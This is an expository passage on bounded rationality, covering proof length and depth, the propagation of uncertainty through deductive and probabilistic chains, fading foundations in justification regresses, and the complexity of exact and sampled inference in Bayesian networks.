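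Depth and number of steps can rank the same problems in opposite orders. Suppose someone knows p₀ and a thousand conditionals, "if p₀ then p₁", "if p₁ then p₂" and so on. She needs a thousand applications of modus ponens to reach the last sentence, but the proof has depth 0. The argument about p, q and r takes only a handful of steps and has depth 1. Even the inference from "if p then q" and "if q then r" to "if p then r" has depth 1, because the reasoner must first suppose p. Modus tollens has depth 0, like modus ponens, so depth does not explain why people find modus tollens harder.

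These logics deal only with "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines a similar series for arguments that involve "all" and "some".

### The same conclusion under different rules

If 11 pigeons fly into 10 holes, at least two of them must share a hole. This is obvious to anyone who can count, but how far the conclusion lies from its premises depends greatly on the rules of proof.

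We can state the problem in propositional logic with a simple sentence for each combination of pigeon and hole, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7". We need 11 premises to state that each pigeon is in some hole, and another 550 to state that no two pigeons share a hole, one for each of the 55 pairs of pigeons and each of the 10 holes. These 561 premises cannot all be true, and the task is to derive a contradiction from them.

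Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, popular in computer science because it is easy to automate. The rule lets us infer "C or D" from "C or p" and "D or not-p". Armin Haken proved in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes, so even a better search method cannot find a short one.

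Ordinary textbook systems, whose rules apply to formulas of any shape, do much better. In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed how to get short proofs if the system also permits abbreviations. Their method removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. If a pigeon sits in the last hole, we move it to the hole that the last pigeon occupied, then ignore the last pigeon and the last hole. A new sentence, "after the move, pigeon i is in hole j", abbreviates a formula built from three old ones. Repeating this reduces 11 pigeons and 10 holes to two pigeons and one hole. Without abbreviations, the formulas triple in size with each removal.

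Samuel Buss avoided this growth in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (1987). He built formulas that count how many sentences in a list are true, and used them to reproduce the ordinary argument that there are more pigeons than holes. The resulting proofs have polynomial length and use no abbreviations.

These short proofs use formulas that do not occur in the problem. Logicians call a proof analytic if it contains only parts of its premises and conclusion, and D'Agostino and colleagues note that analytic proofs in classical propositional logic can be exponentially longer than other proofs. But a search for an analytic proof has only finitely many sentences to consider. Allowing any sentence may shorten the proof but make it harder to find. This conflict does not arise at depth 0, where D'Agostino and colleagues prove that anything provable from premises consistent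 at that depth has an analytic proof at least as short as any other proof.

### Why arithmetic has no computable limit

In propositional logic, we can say in advance how long a proof might need to be. A truth table lists every assignment of true and false to the simple sentences, which gives an exponential limit that is easy to calculate. But for Peano arithmetic, there is no computable function f such that every theorem with n symbols has a proof with at most f(n) symbols.

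The proof is short. Suppose there were such a function.

1. Take any sentence S of arithmetic, count its symbols to get n, and calculate f(n).
2. Formal proofs use a finite alphabet, so only finitely many strings of symbols have length f(n) or less. List them all.
3. Check each string to see whether it is a proof of S. This is a mechanical task.
4. If one of them is, S is a theorem. If none is, S is not a theorem, because a theorem of that length would have a proof on the list.

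We could use this procedure to determine, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem. But no procedure can do that if the axioms are consistent, so f does not exist.

The argument applies to any computable function, however fast it grows. Let f(n) be a million raised to the power of a million, n times over. For some n, there is still a theorem with n symbols that has no proof shorter than f(n). There are infinitely many such theorems, because if there were only finitely many, we could list them in a table and use it to correct f. For each n, only finitely many theorems have n symbols, so one of their shortest proofs is the longest, but we cannot calculate its length for every n.

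An agent who searches for a proof up to any length she calculates from the length of the sentence alone, and finds none, cannot in general conclude that the sentence is not a theorem. She can for some families of questions, such as whether a number is composite. A proof that a number is composite needs only two factors and a multiplication, so its maximum length is easy to calculate, and Mersenne's only difficulty was finding the factors.

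### When is knowledge feasible?

Artemov and Kuznets use these ideas to test whether a theory of knowledge describes agents with realistic powers. They identify an agent with the system of inference it uses, and consider the sentences of that system that attribute knowledge, such as "the agent knows F". If the system proves such a sentence, F should be something the agent could feasibly prove. They make this precise in two tests, both from work by Artemov in 2005:

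- **Weak test:** whenever the system proves that the agent knows F, F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the knowledge sentence.
- **Strong test:** some polynomial-time procedure takes any such knowledge sentence and constructs a proof of F.

The weak test requires only that a short proof exists. The strong test also requires a quick way of finding it.

Both tests compare the work with the length of the knowledge sentence, because that sentence may contain information that F lacks. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem never helped anyone prove it. By contrast, the computer program Coq has produced a formal proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. A human probably couldn't check the proof, but another computer can. A knowledge sentence that included this proof would be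 very long, so the tests would allow correspondingly more work.

In standard epistemic logic, a knowledge sentence carries no such information. It consists of F with one more symbol in front, and the logic proves it exactly when it proves F. This is why standard logics fail the weak test, unless NP = co-NP:

1. If such a logic passed, every F it proves would have a proof of length polynomial in the length of F.
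2. Checking a proof takes polynomial time, so the question "is F provable?" would be in NP.
3. Among the formulas the logic proves are all the logical truths of propositional logic, and it proves no other purely propositional formula.
4. Every problem in co-NP can be translated, in polynomial time, into the question whether some propositional formula is a logical truth.
5. So every problem in co-NP would be in NP, and the two classes would be the same.

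Passing the strong test would have an even more surprising consequence, which is that P would equal NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. We could find out in polynomial time whether F is a logical truth by putting the knowledge symbol in front of it, running the procedure, and checking whether the output is a proof of F. We could then also find out in polynomial time whether a formula G can be true, since it can be true exactly when not-G is not a logical truth. That problem is NP-hard, so every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists expect both equations to be false, though nobody has proved it.

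Artemov and Kuznets show that counting lines instead of symbols doesn't help, at least for the usual systems with a few axiom patterns and two rules, even though a proof with few lines can contain very long ones. A quick procedure can take just the outline of a proof (which pattern or rule each line uses, and which earlier lines it relies on), work out the most general sentence it proves, and check whether F fits. A short outline can therefore stand in for a short proof, and these logics still fail unless NP = co-NP. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that the fault lies in the form of the knowledge sentence, which cannot include the agent's reasons.

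Artemov and Kuznets apply the same idea to noughts and crosses and chess. Someone who feasibly knows a strategy that never loses at noughts and crosses should have enough information to recover the proof that it never loses. An average adult can store that much because the board is symmetrical, which reduces the nine opening moves, for example, to three: a corner, an edge or the centre. A child may learn the right moves by heart and still be unable to recover the proof. They regard this as trusting what someone has announced, which requires that somebody else worked it out first, and nobody has done that for chess.

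The comparison is loose. The formal tests concern how quickly the work grows as sentences get longer, whereas chess on an ordinary board is a single finite problem. Even work that grows only polynomially can be far too much for any real agent. So a theory that fails the tests ignores how much computation reasoning takes, but one that passes may still require more than anyone could do in time.

### Why Mersenne's error stayed isolated

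Mersenne's beliefs were inconsistent and so entailed every sentence, yet his error did not spread to the rest of his arithmetic. Gaifman attributes this to the length of the deductions. When the deductions connecting two propositions are long and nobody knows them, it is as if the propositions were independent, and a mistake about one does not affect beliefs about the other.

Suppose someone had derived "6 is odd" from the axioms together with Mersenne's claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Adding the easy proof that 6 is even would have given them a contradiction, and therefore a proof that 2^67 − 1 is composite. Any derivation of an obvious absurdity from the claim is thus only a few lines short of a refutation. So finding such a derivation cannot be much easier than finding a refutation, which took more than two centuries.

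His error did have false consequences that were easy to derive, such as that 2^66 × (2^67 − 1) is a perfect number, which was the ninth entry on his list. But this was no easier to disprove than the original claim. Deriving any falsehood from his claim and then disproving that falsehood would refute the claim, so if the refutation is hard to find, either the derivation or the disproof must be hard to find as well.

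Distant propositions only seem independent, and they stop seeming so once people know of a connection between them. Mersenne's rule about powers of 2 supported the claim that 2^67 − 1 is prime and, since 257 = 2^8 + 1, the claim that 2^257 − 1 is prime too. If he had learned that 2^67 − 1 is composite, he would have had to give up the rule, and with it a reason for believing that 2^257 − 1 is prime, but he would have remained just as confident in multiplication.

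### Do people fail more often as steps are added?

In *Logical Abilities in Children* (1974–76), the psychologist Daniel Osherson tested whether the inference steps an argument needs predict how difficult it is. Lance Rips took up the same question in *Cognitive Processes in Propositional Reasoning* (1983). He showed people written arguments and asked whether each conclusion had to be true if the premises were. He assumed that the mind has a stock of inference rules, each available on a given occasion only with a certain probability. People should then fail more often on arguments that need several rules than on those that need one, and more often still on those that need a rarely available rule. The model fitted the pattern of answers well, but Rips estimated the availability of the rules from those same answers, so the fit is weaker support than it may seem.

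*Some Empirical Justification for a Theory of Natural Propositional Logic* (Braine, Reiser and Rumain, 1984) used easier problems, about which letters were on an imaginary blackboard. People made few mistakes, so the main measure was how difficult they rated each problem. They rated problems with more steps as harder, and the predictions improved when each rule had its own difficulty. Longer deductions usually come with more words to read, so the analysis also had to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the length of the text.

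According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining the situations in which the premises are true and checking whether the conclusion is true in all of them, rather than by applying rules to sentences. On this theory, an argument is hard when people have to keep several situations in mind, and the number of steps predicts difficulty only because arguments with more steps often involve more situations. Modus tollens, for instance, is harder than modus ponens because people who hear "if A then B" first imagine a situation with both A and B, and need further effort to think of the others.

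The theory also accounts for people's reluctance to infer "A or B" from A. This inference takes one step in most textbook systems, but it replaces definite information with something vaguer. Defenders of mental rules can plausibly reply that the mind has no such rule, but this reply shows how much freedom they have in choosing which steps to count. The objection also suggests that depth may sometimes be a better guide to human difficulty than step counts, since reasoning by cases requires a person to consider more than one situation.

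To separate the two explanations, we need problems in which the number of steps varies but the number of situations does not. An experiment by Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, comes close, although they designed it to study time pressure. Participants saw a machine with five coloured lights in a chain. Each light either always matched its neighbour or always did the opposite. Participants learned these links by predicting one light from the next, in blocks of 16 questions, until they got at least 15 right in two successive blocks. They then answered 40 questions, without taking notes, in which they could be asked to predict any light from any other. Half of the 162 participants analysed had five seconds for each answer, and the rest had no limit. Once a participant knows the state of one light, only one state of the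 machine is possible, so the number of situations is the same however far away the light to be predicted is.

Accuracy fell with the distance between lights. The odds of a correct answer were about 0.63 times as high for lights three or four links apart as for lights two links apart, but the 95% interval ran from 0.40 to 0.999, so the evidence for this difference is weak. The difference between neighbours and all other pairs was clearer, with an odds ratio of 0.31. People without a time limit also took about 1.7 seconds longer over lights that were not neighbours.

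The time limit lowered accuracy at every distance, though Prystawski and Goodman had expected it to make people guess about distant lights but barely affect their answers about neighbouring ones. They suggest that people under time pressure still work through the chain but make more errors at each link. Because each light is either on or off, two errors cancel out, and the answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. If e is the chance of an error at each link, the chance of a correct answer after n links is (1 + (1 − 2e)^n)/2.

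| Chance of error at each link | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 53% | 51% |

The observed pattern resembles a rise in the error rate. Small language models showed the same pattern when they were trained on the same links and then made to answer after only part of their usual computation at each link. But the experiment counted late answers as wrong, so some of the drop in accuracy under time pressure may reflect slowness rather than faulty inference.

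The decline with distance is still a problem for the view that only the number of situations matters, though a mental-model theorist could attribute it to the strain of remembering more lights. The diagram of the chain stayed on the screen throughout, so participants always knew which links to follow. The experiment therefore measured only the difficulty of taking the steps, whereas Mersenne had failed to find them.

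## Uncertain links: how support fades along a chain

A perfect deducer would have known Cole's factors as soon as she understood the question. She would still have trouble with long arguments about the world, because their premises are rarely certain and small doubts accumulate. This uncertainty is empirical, so more thinking would not remove it.

### Adding up the doubts

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) describes a student, John, who reads a notice saying that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright, who says he is hurrying to another appointment. John infers that Dullard is lecturing and goes to the pub. His argument is valid, but the notice may be wrong and Bright may be lying. How confident can John be that Dullard is lecturing?

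Define the uncertainty of a proposition as 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If John gives each of his two premises a credence of 0.99, he must give the conclusion at least 0.98. The theorem usually carries the name of the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing it in 1966. The proof is short:

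1. The argument is valid, so the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.
2. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore at most the probability that at least one premise is false.
3. That probability is at most the sum of the premises' separate uncertainties, because the sum counts every case in which a premise is false at least once.

Edgington illustrates this with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7, just as two propositions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 have at least a 0.7 probability of both being true.

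The conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls as premises are added. If each premise has a probability of 0.95, the minimum is 0.90 with two premises and 0.45 with eleven. With twenty, the premises' uncertainties add up to 1, so the minimum is 0.

Adams and Levine show, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, that no better general guarantee exists. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs all of them, some coherent credences make the conclusion exactly as uncertain as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or certainly false if that sum exceeds 1. For example, in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the claim that a given ticket won't win has an uncertainty of one in a million. Together, these claims about all the tickets entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The uncertainties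 add up because no two of the claims can be false together.

Support fades more slowly if the premises are independent. Eleven premises, each with probability 0.95, are then all true with probability 0.57, and twenty with probability 0.36. But logic alone does not establish that premises are independent. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, and they call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but would give its conclusion no support without such an assumption.

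The lottery also affects closure under conjunction, one of the two single-step forms of closure. If believing something means having a high credence in it, even a perfect deducer should not always believe "A and B" when she believes A and believes B. Edgington mentions an author who believes each statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. She has not missed any consequence of her beliefs. Her confidence that two of the statements are both true is only slightly lower than her confidence in each, but her confidence that hundreds are all true may be close to zero.

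She can avoid this by drawing a conclusion that does not need every premise. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be rash, but "at least 600" seems reasonable because it allows for some wrong reports. In a variant, all 1,000 people say they are Democrats, and each report has an uncertainty of 0.02, so the expected number of wrong reports is 20. The conclusion "more than 900 are Democrats" fails only if at least 100 reports are wrong. The chance of that cannot exceed 20/100, or 0.2, since otherwise the expected number would be above 20. The conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.8, even if the errors are not independent, whereas the premises do not guarantee any probability above 0 for "all 1,000 are Democrats".

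### Support is not transitive

Premises can also support a conclusion without entailing it. A supports B if learning A raises the probability of B, so that P(B | A) > P(B). Unlike entailment, support is not always transitive, so A can support B and B can support C without A supporting C.

Suppose a fair die is rolled. "Two" supports "even", because it raises the probability of an even number from 1/2 to 1. "Even" supports "above three", because two of the three even numbers are above three, which raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. But if the die shows two, it cannot show a number above three. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives a similar example with playing cards, in which "heart" supports "red" and "red" supports "diamond", but no heart is a diamond.

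In both examples the first link is an entailment, so making that link certain does not help. Making the second link certain does not always help either. Roche discusses a case adapted from Dretske, in which an animal looks like a zebra. This supports "it is a zebra", which entails "it is not a cleverly disguised mule". Suppose, with invented figures, that one animal in 50 is a zebra, one in 10,000 is a disguised mule, and nothing else looks like a zebra. Seeing that an animal looks like a zebra raises the probability that it is one from 0.02 to about 0.995. It also lowers the probability that the animal is not a disguised mule from 0.9999 to about 0.995, because it rules out all the animals that are neither zebras nor disguised mules. The entailment still ensures that "not a disguised mule" is at least as probable as "zebra".

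### When support carries over

Support carries over from A to C through B if B screens off A from C, which means that once we know whether B is true, A tells us nothing more about C:

- P(C | A and B) = P(C | B);
- P(C | A and not-B) = P(C | not-B).

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proved this in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003). Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober had proved a corresponding result about causes in 1983, according to Atkinson and Peijnenburg's *Screening off generalized* (2021). The die violates the condition, because someone who knows that the number is even still learns that it is not above three when told that it is a two.

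Screening off also tells us how much support survives:

1. Either B is true or it isn't, so P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) + P(not-B | A) × P(C | A and not-B).
2. By screening off, we can drop A from the probabilities of C. This gives P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not-B | A) × P(C | not-B).
3. Since P(not-B | A) = 1 − P(B | A), this equals P(C | not-B) + P(B | A) × [P(C | B) − P(C | not-B)].
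4. The same holds with not-A in place of A. If learning A makes no difference to C once we know about B, neither does learning not-A.
5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the product rule:

P(C | A) − P(C | not-A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not-B)].

Each difference measures how much the probability of one proposition depends on whether the previous one is true. It is positive exactly when the previous proposition supports the next, so two supporting links give a positive product, which is Shogenji's result. Two negative differences also give a positive product, so if A makes B less likely and B makes C less likely, A makes C more likely. *Transitivity and partial screening off* points out that disconfirmation is therefore not transitive under screening off.

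Suppose Smith reports the colour of a card drawn at random and is right 95% of the time. The probability that the card is red is 0.95 if he says "red" and 0.05 if he says "black", a difference of 0.9. The probability that it is a heart is 0.5 if it is red and 0 if it is black, a difference of 0.5. The product of these differences, 0.45, is the difference Smith's report makes to the probability of a heart, which is 0.475 if he says "red" and 0.025 if he says "black".

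No difference can be greater than 1, so the product is never larger than either of its factors, and it is smaller than both unless one link is perfect. Support also weakens along a chain when it is measured in other ways. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji examine thirteen measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. On all of them, support falls with every link if each proposition supports the next, each screens off the original evidence from the next, and no neighbours entail each other. Without screening off, support can grow. In one of their examples, learning that a card is a king, a queen, a jack or the ace of hearts raises the probability that it is a heart from 1/4 to 4/13. That it is a heart supports its being a king, a queen or the ace of hearts, but the original evidence raises the probability of this last proposition much more, from 9/52 to 9/13.

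Shogenji thinks that screening off usually holds for testimony, memory and perception. Once we know whether the card is red, Smith's saying so no longer matters. There are exceptions. Suppose the Dalai Lama says, in Hindi, that he lives in India. His living there is some evidence that he speaks Hindi, but his statement is better evidence, and remains so once we know where he lives. Roche therefore weakens the condition, requiring only that A never make C *less* likely once we know whether B is true. A then still supports C, and the product rule gives the smallest difference that A can make to C.

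### Ten links and twenty links

The product rule extends to longer chains if each proposition screens off everything before it from everything after it. The influence of the first proposition on the last is then the product of the differences for all the links. Propositions connected by several routes need a more complex calculation.

Suppose each yes/no variable in a row is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and neighbours agree with probability 0.95. The difference between the probabilities of agreement and disagreement is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for one link and 0.9^n for n links, so the last variable matches the first with probability (1 + 0.9^n)/2. The same formula applies to the chain of coloured lights with a 5% chance of error at each link. In that example a person made the errors, but here the irregularities are in the world, so even a reasoner who calculates perfectly faces them.

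| Links | Guaranteed by Adams's theorem | Every pair of neighbours agrees | Last value matches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The second column treats the chain as a deductive argument, with "these neighbours agree" as a premise for each link. The third column is higher because the links in this example are independent. The last column is higher still because two disagreements cancel out, so the final value can be right even when the argument for it contains false premises.

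Someone who knows the first value is nearly certain of the second but can do little better than guess the twenty-first. As the chain gets longer, her credence about the last value approaches 0.5, which is what it would be if she had never learned the first. So a long chain returns the conclusion to its original probability rather than making it improbable.

The calculation also needs two numbers for each link: how probable the next proposition is if the previous one is true, and how probable it is if the previous one is false. People who argue step by step often give only the first. Suppose we are certain of a starting proposition and know only that each later one has probability 0.95 if the one before it is true. After ten links, the last proposition could have any probability from 0.60 to 0.97, and after twenty, any from 0.36 to 0.98. Logicians call this widening of the range as premises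 are added "degradation", and *Degradation in Probability Logic* notes that in the extreme case the conclusion may have any probability between 0 and 1.

### Fading foundations

The same mathematics applies to an old problem about justification. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason needs another, the chain of reasons seems to go on forever. Foundationalists hold that it must end in beliefs that need no further support. Some have argued that an endless chain of merely probable reasons would give the belief it supports either no definite probability or a probability of zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2010) reply in *The Solvability of Probabilistic Regresses* that a proposition can have a definite probability above zero even if its chain of reasons never ends.

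An example with invented figures shows how. Scribes copy a manuscript, each working only from the previous copy. A scribe who sees a certain word spelled correctly copies it correctly with probability 0.99. A scribe who sees it misspelled notices and corrects it with probability 0.9. The word is therefore correct in a given copy with probability

0.9 + 0.09 × (the probability that it was correct in the previous copy),

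where 0.09 is the difference between 0.99 and 0.9. We can replace the probability for the previous copy with the same expression for the copy before it, and so on. After n copies, the probability is

After n links, the probability that the proposition is correct is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09² + … + 0.9 × 0.09^(n−1) + 0.09^n × p, where p is the probability that it was correct in the original. Only the last term depends on the original, and each added link reduces that term to 9% of its previous value.

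The last term soon becomes negligible, and the others add up to about 0.989. The third copy is correct with probability 0.9890 if the original was correct, and 0.9883 if it was wrong. Scribes can correct mistakes as well as make them. The argument that an endless chain must lead to zero leaves this out and counts only the chance that every scribe copies a correct word correctly, which does shrink towards zero.

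In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe how the influence of a remote ground on the target tends to zero as a probabilistic chain grows. The target's probability depends increasingly on the conditional probabilities that link the propositions. A foundationalist can still insist that the chain has a first member, but it matters less and less what that member is.

The influence fades to zero only if the product of the differences does. The product fades to zero whenever every difference is below some fixed number less than 1, even 0.999, but it need not if the links keep getting stronger. In the row of yes/no variables, suppose neighbours disagree with probability 0.05 at the first link, 0.025 at the second, and half the previous probability at each later link. The product then never falls below 0.81, and the first value remains a good guide to every later one. For positive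 differences, the product fades to zero exactly when the amounts by which they fall short of 1 add up to infinity.

The expression for the target's probability follows from the probability axioms alone, so it holds without screening off. But it measures the influence of *learning* the ground only if the conditional probabilities stay the same when we learn it, which screening off ensures. For the die, P(above three) = 1/3 + 1/3 × P(even). If we learn that the die shows two, P(even) becomes 1, and the formula gives 2/3 for "above three". The correct probability is 0, because the conditional probabilities have changed too.

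One objection is that the conditional probabilities themselves need support. If scribes copied correct words correctly with probability 0.9 and corrected misspelled ones with probability only 0.1, the word would end up correct with probability 0.5 instead of 0.989. The original would again make almost no difference, but our justification for the scribes' figures would matter a great deal. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify an unconditional one, and argues that this is consistent with foundationalism because the conditional probabilities could be the foundations.

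Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that conditional probabilities cannot be foundations in the traditional sense. Such a foundation is a belief that something is the case, such as that the original manuscript had the word right, whereas a conditional probability tells us only how probable one proposition is given another. They could add that a claim about a conditional probability may itself be supported by a further chain, in which the influence of the remote ground fades in the same way. The reply shows that the traditional picture, in which justification passes along the chain from a secure starting point, is at best incomplete. But it does not show that anyone is entitled to the values of the conditional probabilities, which the calculation requires.

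*Probabilistic Regresses and the Availability Problem for Infinitism* (2014) raises a different difficulty: even if an infinite chain gives its target a definite probability, it is unclear how the chain could serve as anyone's *reason*. A bounded agent cannot go through infinitely many propositions. Fading makes this less of a problem for her estimate, because she can stop early. A reader who goes back three copies and knows nothing about any earlier manuscript will be wrong about the probability by less than 0.001. With the yes/no variables, she would have to go back 66 links for the same precision and know how often neighbours agree at each one.

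## Dependence networks: when the calculation is too large

In a single chain, two numbers for each link are enough to calculate how much the first proposition supports the last. But most beliefs are connected by many routes at once. A bounded agent may then have all the probabilities that determine the answer to her question and still be unable to finish the calculation, in which case her uncertainty about the answer is logical rather than empirical.

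### Local tables

A Bayesian network compactly stores a large set of coherent credences. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1986) worked on such networks to try to model how people combine information from several sources. A network consists of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. We find the probability of a complete assignment of values by multiplying the matching entries, one from each table.

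Shehu, in *Bayesian Networks*, uses a standard example with five yes/no variables. A burglary or an earthquake may set off an alarm, and each of two neighbours may phone when it sounds. The five tables need 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 numbers, while a list of all 32 combinations would need 31. The probability that the alarm sounds without a burglary or an earthquake and both neighbours phone is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.00063.

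The tables also determine the probability of one proposition given another that it isn't directly linked to, such as the probability of a burglary given that Mary, one of the neighbours, phones. A burglary has probability 0.001, and Mary phones with probability 0.7 if the alarm sounds. The other three figures are invented for this example: she phones with probability 0.01 if the alarm doesn't sound, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.94 if there is a burglary and 0.0016 if there isn't.

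1. If there is a burglary, Mary phones with probability 0.94 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.01, or about 0.66.
2. If there is no burglary, she phones with probability 0.0016 × 0.7 + 0.9984 × 0.01, or about 0.011.
3. So "burglary and Mary phones" has probability 0.00066, and "no burglary and Mary phones" has probability 0.0111.
4. The probability of a burglary, given that she phones, is 0.00066/(0.00066 + 0.0111), or about 0.056.

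For any two propositions A and C in any network, the probability of C given A is the total probability of the complete assignments in which both are true, divided by the total probability of those in which A is true. This calculation always gives the right answer, but n yes/no variables have 2^n complete assignments.

### A chain and a grid

For a chain of 10,000 yes/no variables, that number has 3,011 digits, but an agent doesn't have to go through every combination of values. An agent who knows the first value can calculate the probability of the second, use it to calculate the probability of the third, and then forget the second. Each link takes the same few multiplications, so a chain twice as long takes twice the work, and a computer can process all 10,000 variables in a fraction of a second. This method is called variable elimination because it removes variables one at a time, keeping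 only what the remaining calculation needs.

The same 10,000 variables could instead form a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, with each variable depending on the one above it and the one to its left. The grid has 19,800 links, only about twice as many as the chain, and its tables contain fewer than 40,000 numbers, which would easily fit on a phone.

Suppose the agent has processed the first 50 rows and wants to forget all but the last of them. The rows above make the 100 variables in row 50 depend on one another, so she needs a probability for every combination of their values, not just one for each variable. That takes a table of 2^100 entries, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that filled in a billion billion entries a second would need about 40,000 years to complete it. Working through the grid column by column, or diagonally, does not avoid the problem.

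Treewidth measures this difference between the chain and the grid. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, define it in roughly this way:

1. Link any two variables that are parents of the same variable, and ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Sort the variables into overlapping groups, so that any two linked variables are together in at least one group.
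3. Arrange the groups in a tree. If a variable is in two groups, it must also be in every group on the path between them.
4. Count the variables in the largest group and subtract 1. The treewidth is the smallest number that any such arrangement can give.

The chain has treewidth 1, because each group can consist of two neighbours. The grid has treewidth 100. If the treewidth is fixed, the time for exact calculation grows in proportion to the size of the network. But it grows exponentially with the treewidth, since each extra yes/no variable in a group doubles that group's table. Finding the best order in which to eliminate the variables is itself NP-hard (CNRS, *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*).

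According to Kwisthout and his co-authors, people who build networks often try to keep the treewidth small by limiting the number of parents each variable has. This is not enough, since the grid has a large treewidth even though none of its variables has more than two parents.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag prove that no exact method that accepts arbitrary networks can run in polynomial time on those with large treewidth, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis, which is stronger than the claim that P and NP differ, holds that the time needed to decide whether a formula can be true grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of simple sentences in it. The theorem does not rule out faster methods that exploit some special feature of a network, such as being drawable without crossing lines. The figure of 2^100 for the grid therefore applies to elimination,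 and there may be a faster way to answer some questions about the grid.

### Cooper's proof

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. He did this by turning a logical formula into a network, so that anyone who could calculate the network's probabilities quickly could also quickly decide whether the formula can be true.

The formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three simple sentences, or their negations, by "or". Take "p or q or r" and "not-p or not-q or not-r". We build the network as follows:

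1. Each simple sentence becomes a variable without parents, which is true with probability 1/2, like the toss of a coin.
2. Each clause becomes a variable whose parents are the three sentences in it. Its table contains only 0s and 1s, so it is true exactly when the clause is.
3. A row of "and" variables combines the clauses. Each is true exactly when the previous "and" variable and the next clause are both true.
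4. The last "and" variable is therefore true exactly when every clause is true.

Each of the 2^n assignments of true and false to the n simple sentences is equally likely, so the probability that the last variable is true is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula divided by 2^n. In the example, the first clause rules out only the assignment in which p, q and r are all false, and the second rules out only the one in which they are all true. Six of the eight assignments remain, so the probability is 0.75. In general, the probability is above 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

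The third step uses a row of "and" variables because a single variable with every clause as a parent would need a table that takes too long to write down. With 50 clauses, the table would have 2^50 rows.

Multiplying the exact probability by 2^n gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, which is more information than whether the formula can be true. Counting these assignments is in the class #P, which complexity theorists believe to be much harder than NP, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

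The proof may seem to demand unreasonable precision. If a formula with 50 simple sentences has one satisfying assignment, the last variable has a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion. An agent could treat this as 0 for almost any practical purpose.

### What sampling can do

An agent who needs only a rough answer can simulate the network. She starts with the variables that have no parents and picks a value for each at random, using the probabilities in its table. She then does the same for their children, given the values she has picked, and continues until every variable has a value. If she repeats this many times, the fraction of samples in which a proposition is true estimates its probability.

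She can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples are enough. If p is the proposition's true probability and s is the fraction of n independent samples in which it holds, the chance that p and s differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calculates that 185 samples are enough to keep the error below 0.1 in at least 95% of cases, and that 18,445 are enough to keep it below 0.01 equally often.

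These numbers don't depend on the size of the network. Each sample of the grid takes 10,000 random choices, so 18,445 samples take about 184 million, which a computer can do in a few seconds. The agent can also estimate the probability of the bottom right variable given the top left one. The top left variable has no parents, so she can set it to its known value and sample the rest as before. Variable elimination would need the table with 2^100 entries to answer the same question exactly.

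Sampling is harder when the evidence comes later in the network than the variable she is asking about, as when we infer a burglary from a phone call. The simplest method is to run the simulation as before and throw away every sample that doesn't match the evidence. In the textbook's example, someone wants to know whether anyone has tampered with a fire alarm, given that there is smoke but no report of people leaving the building. This evidence has a probability of 0.0128, so only about 13 of every 1,000 samples match it. To keep 18,445 samples, she would need to generate about 1.4 million.

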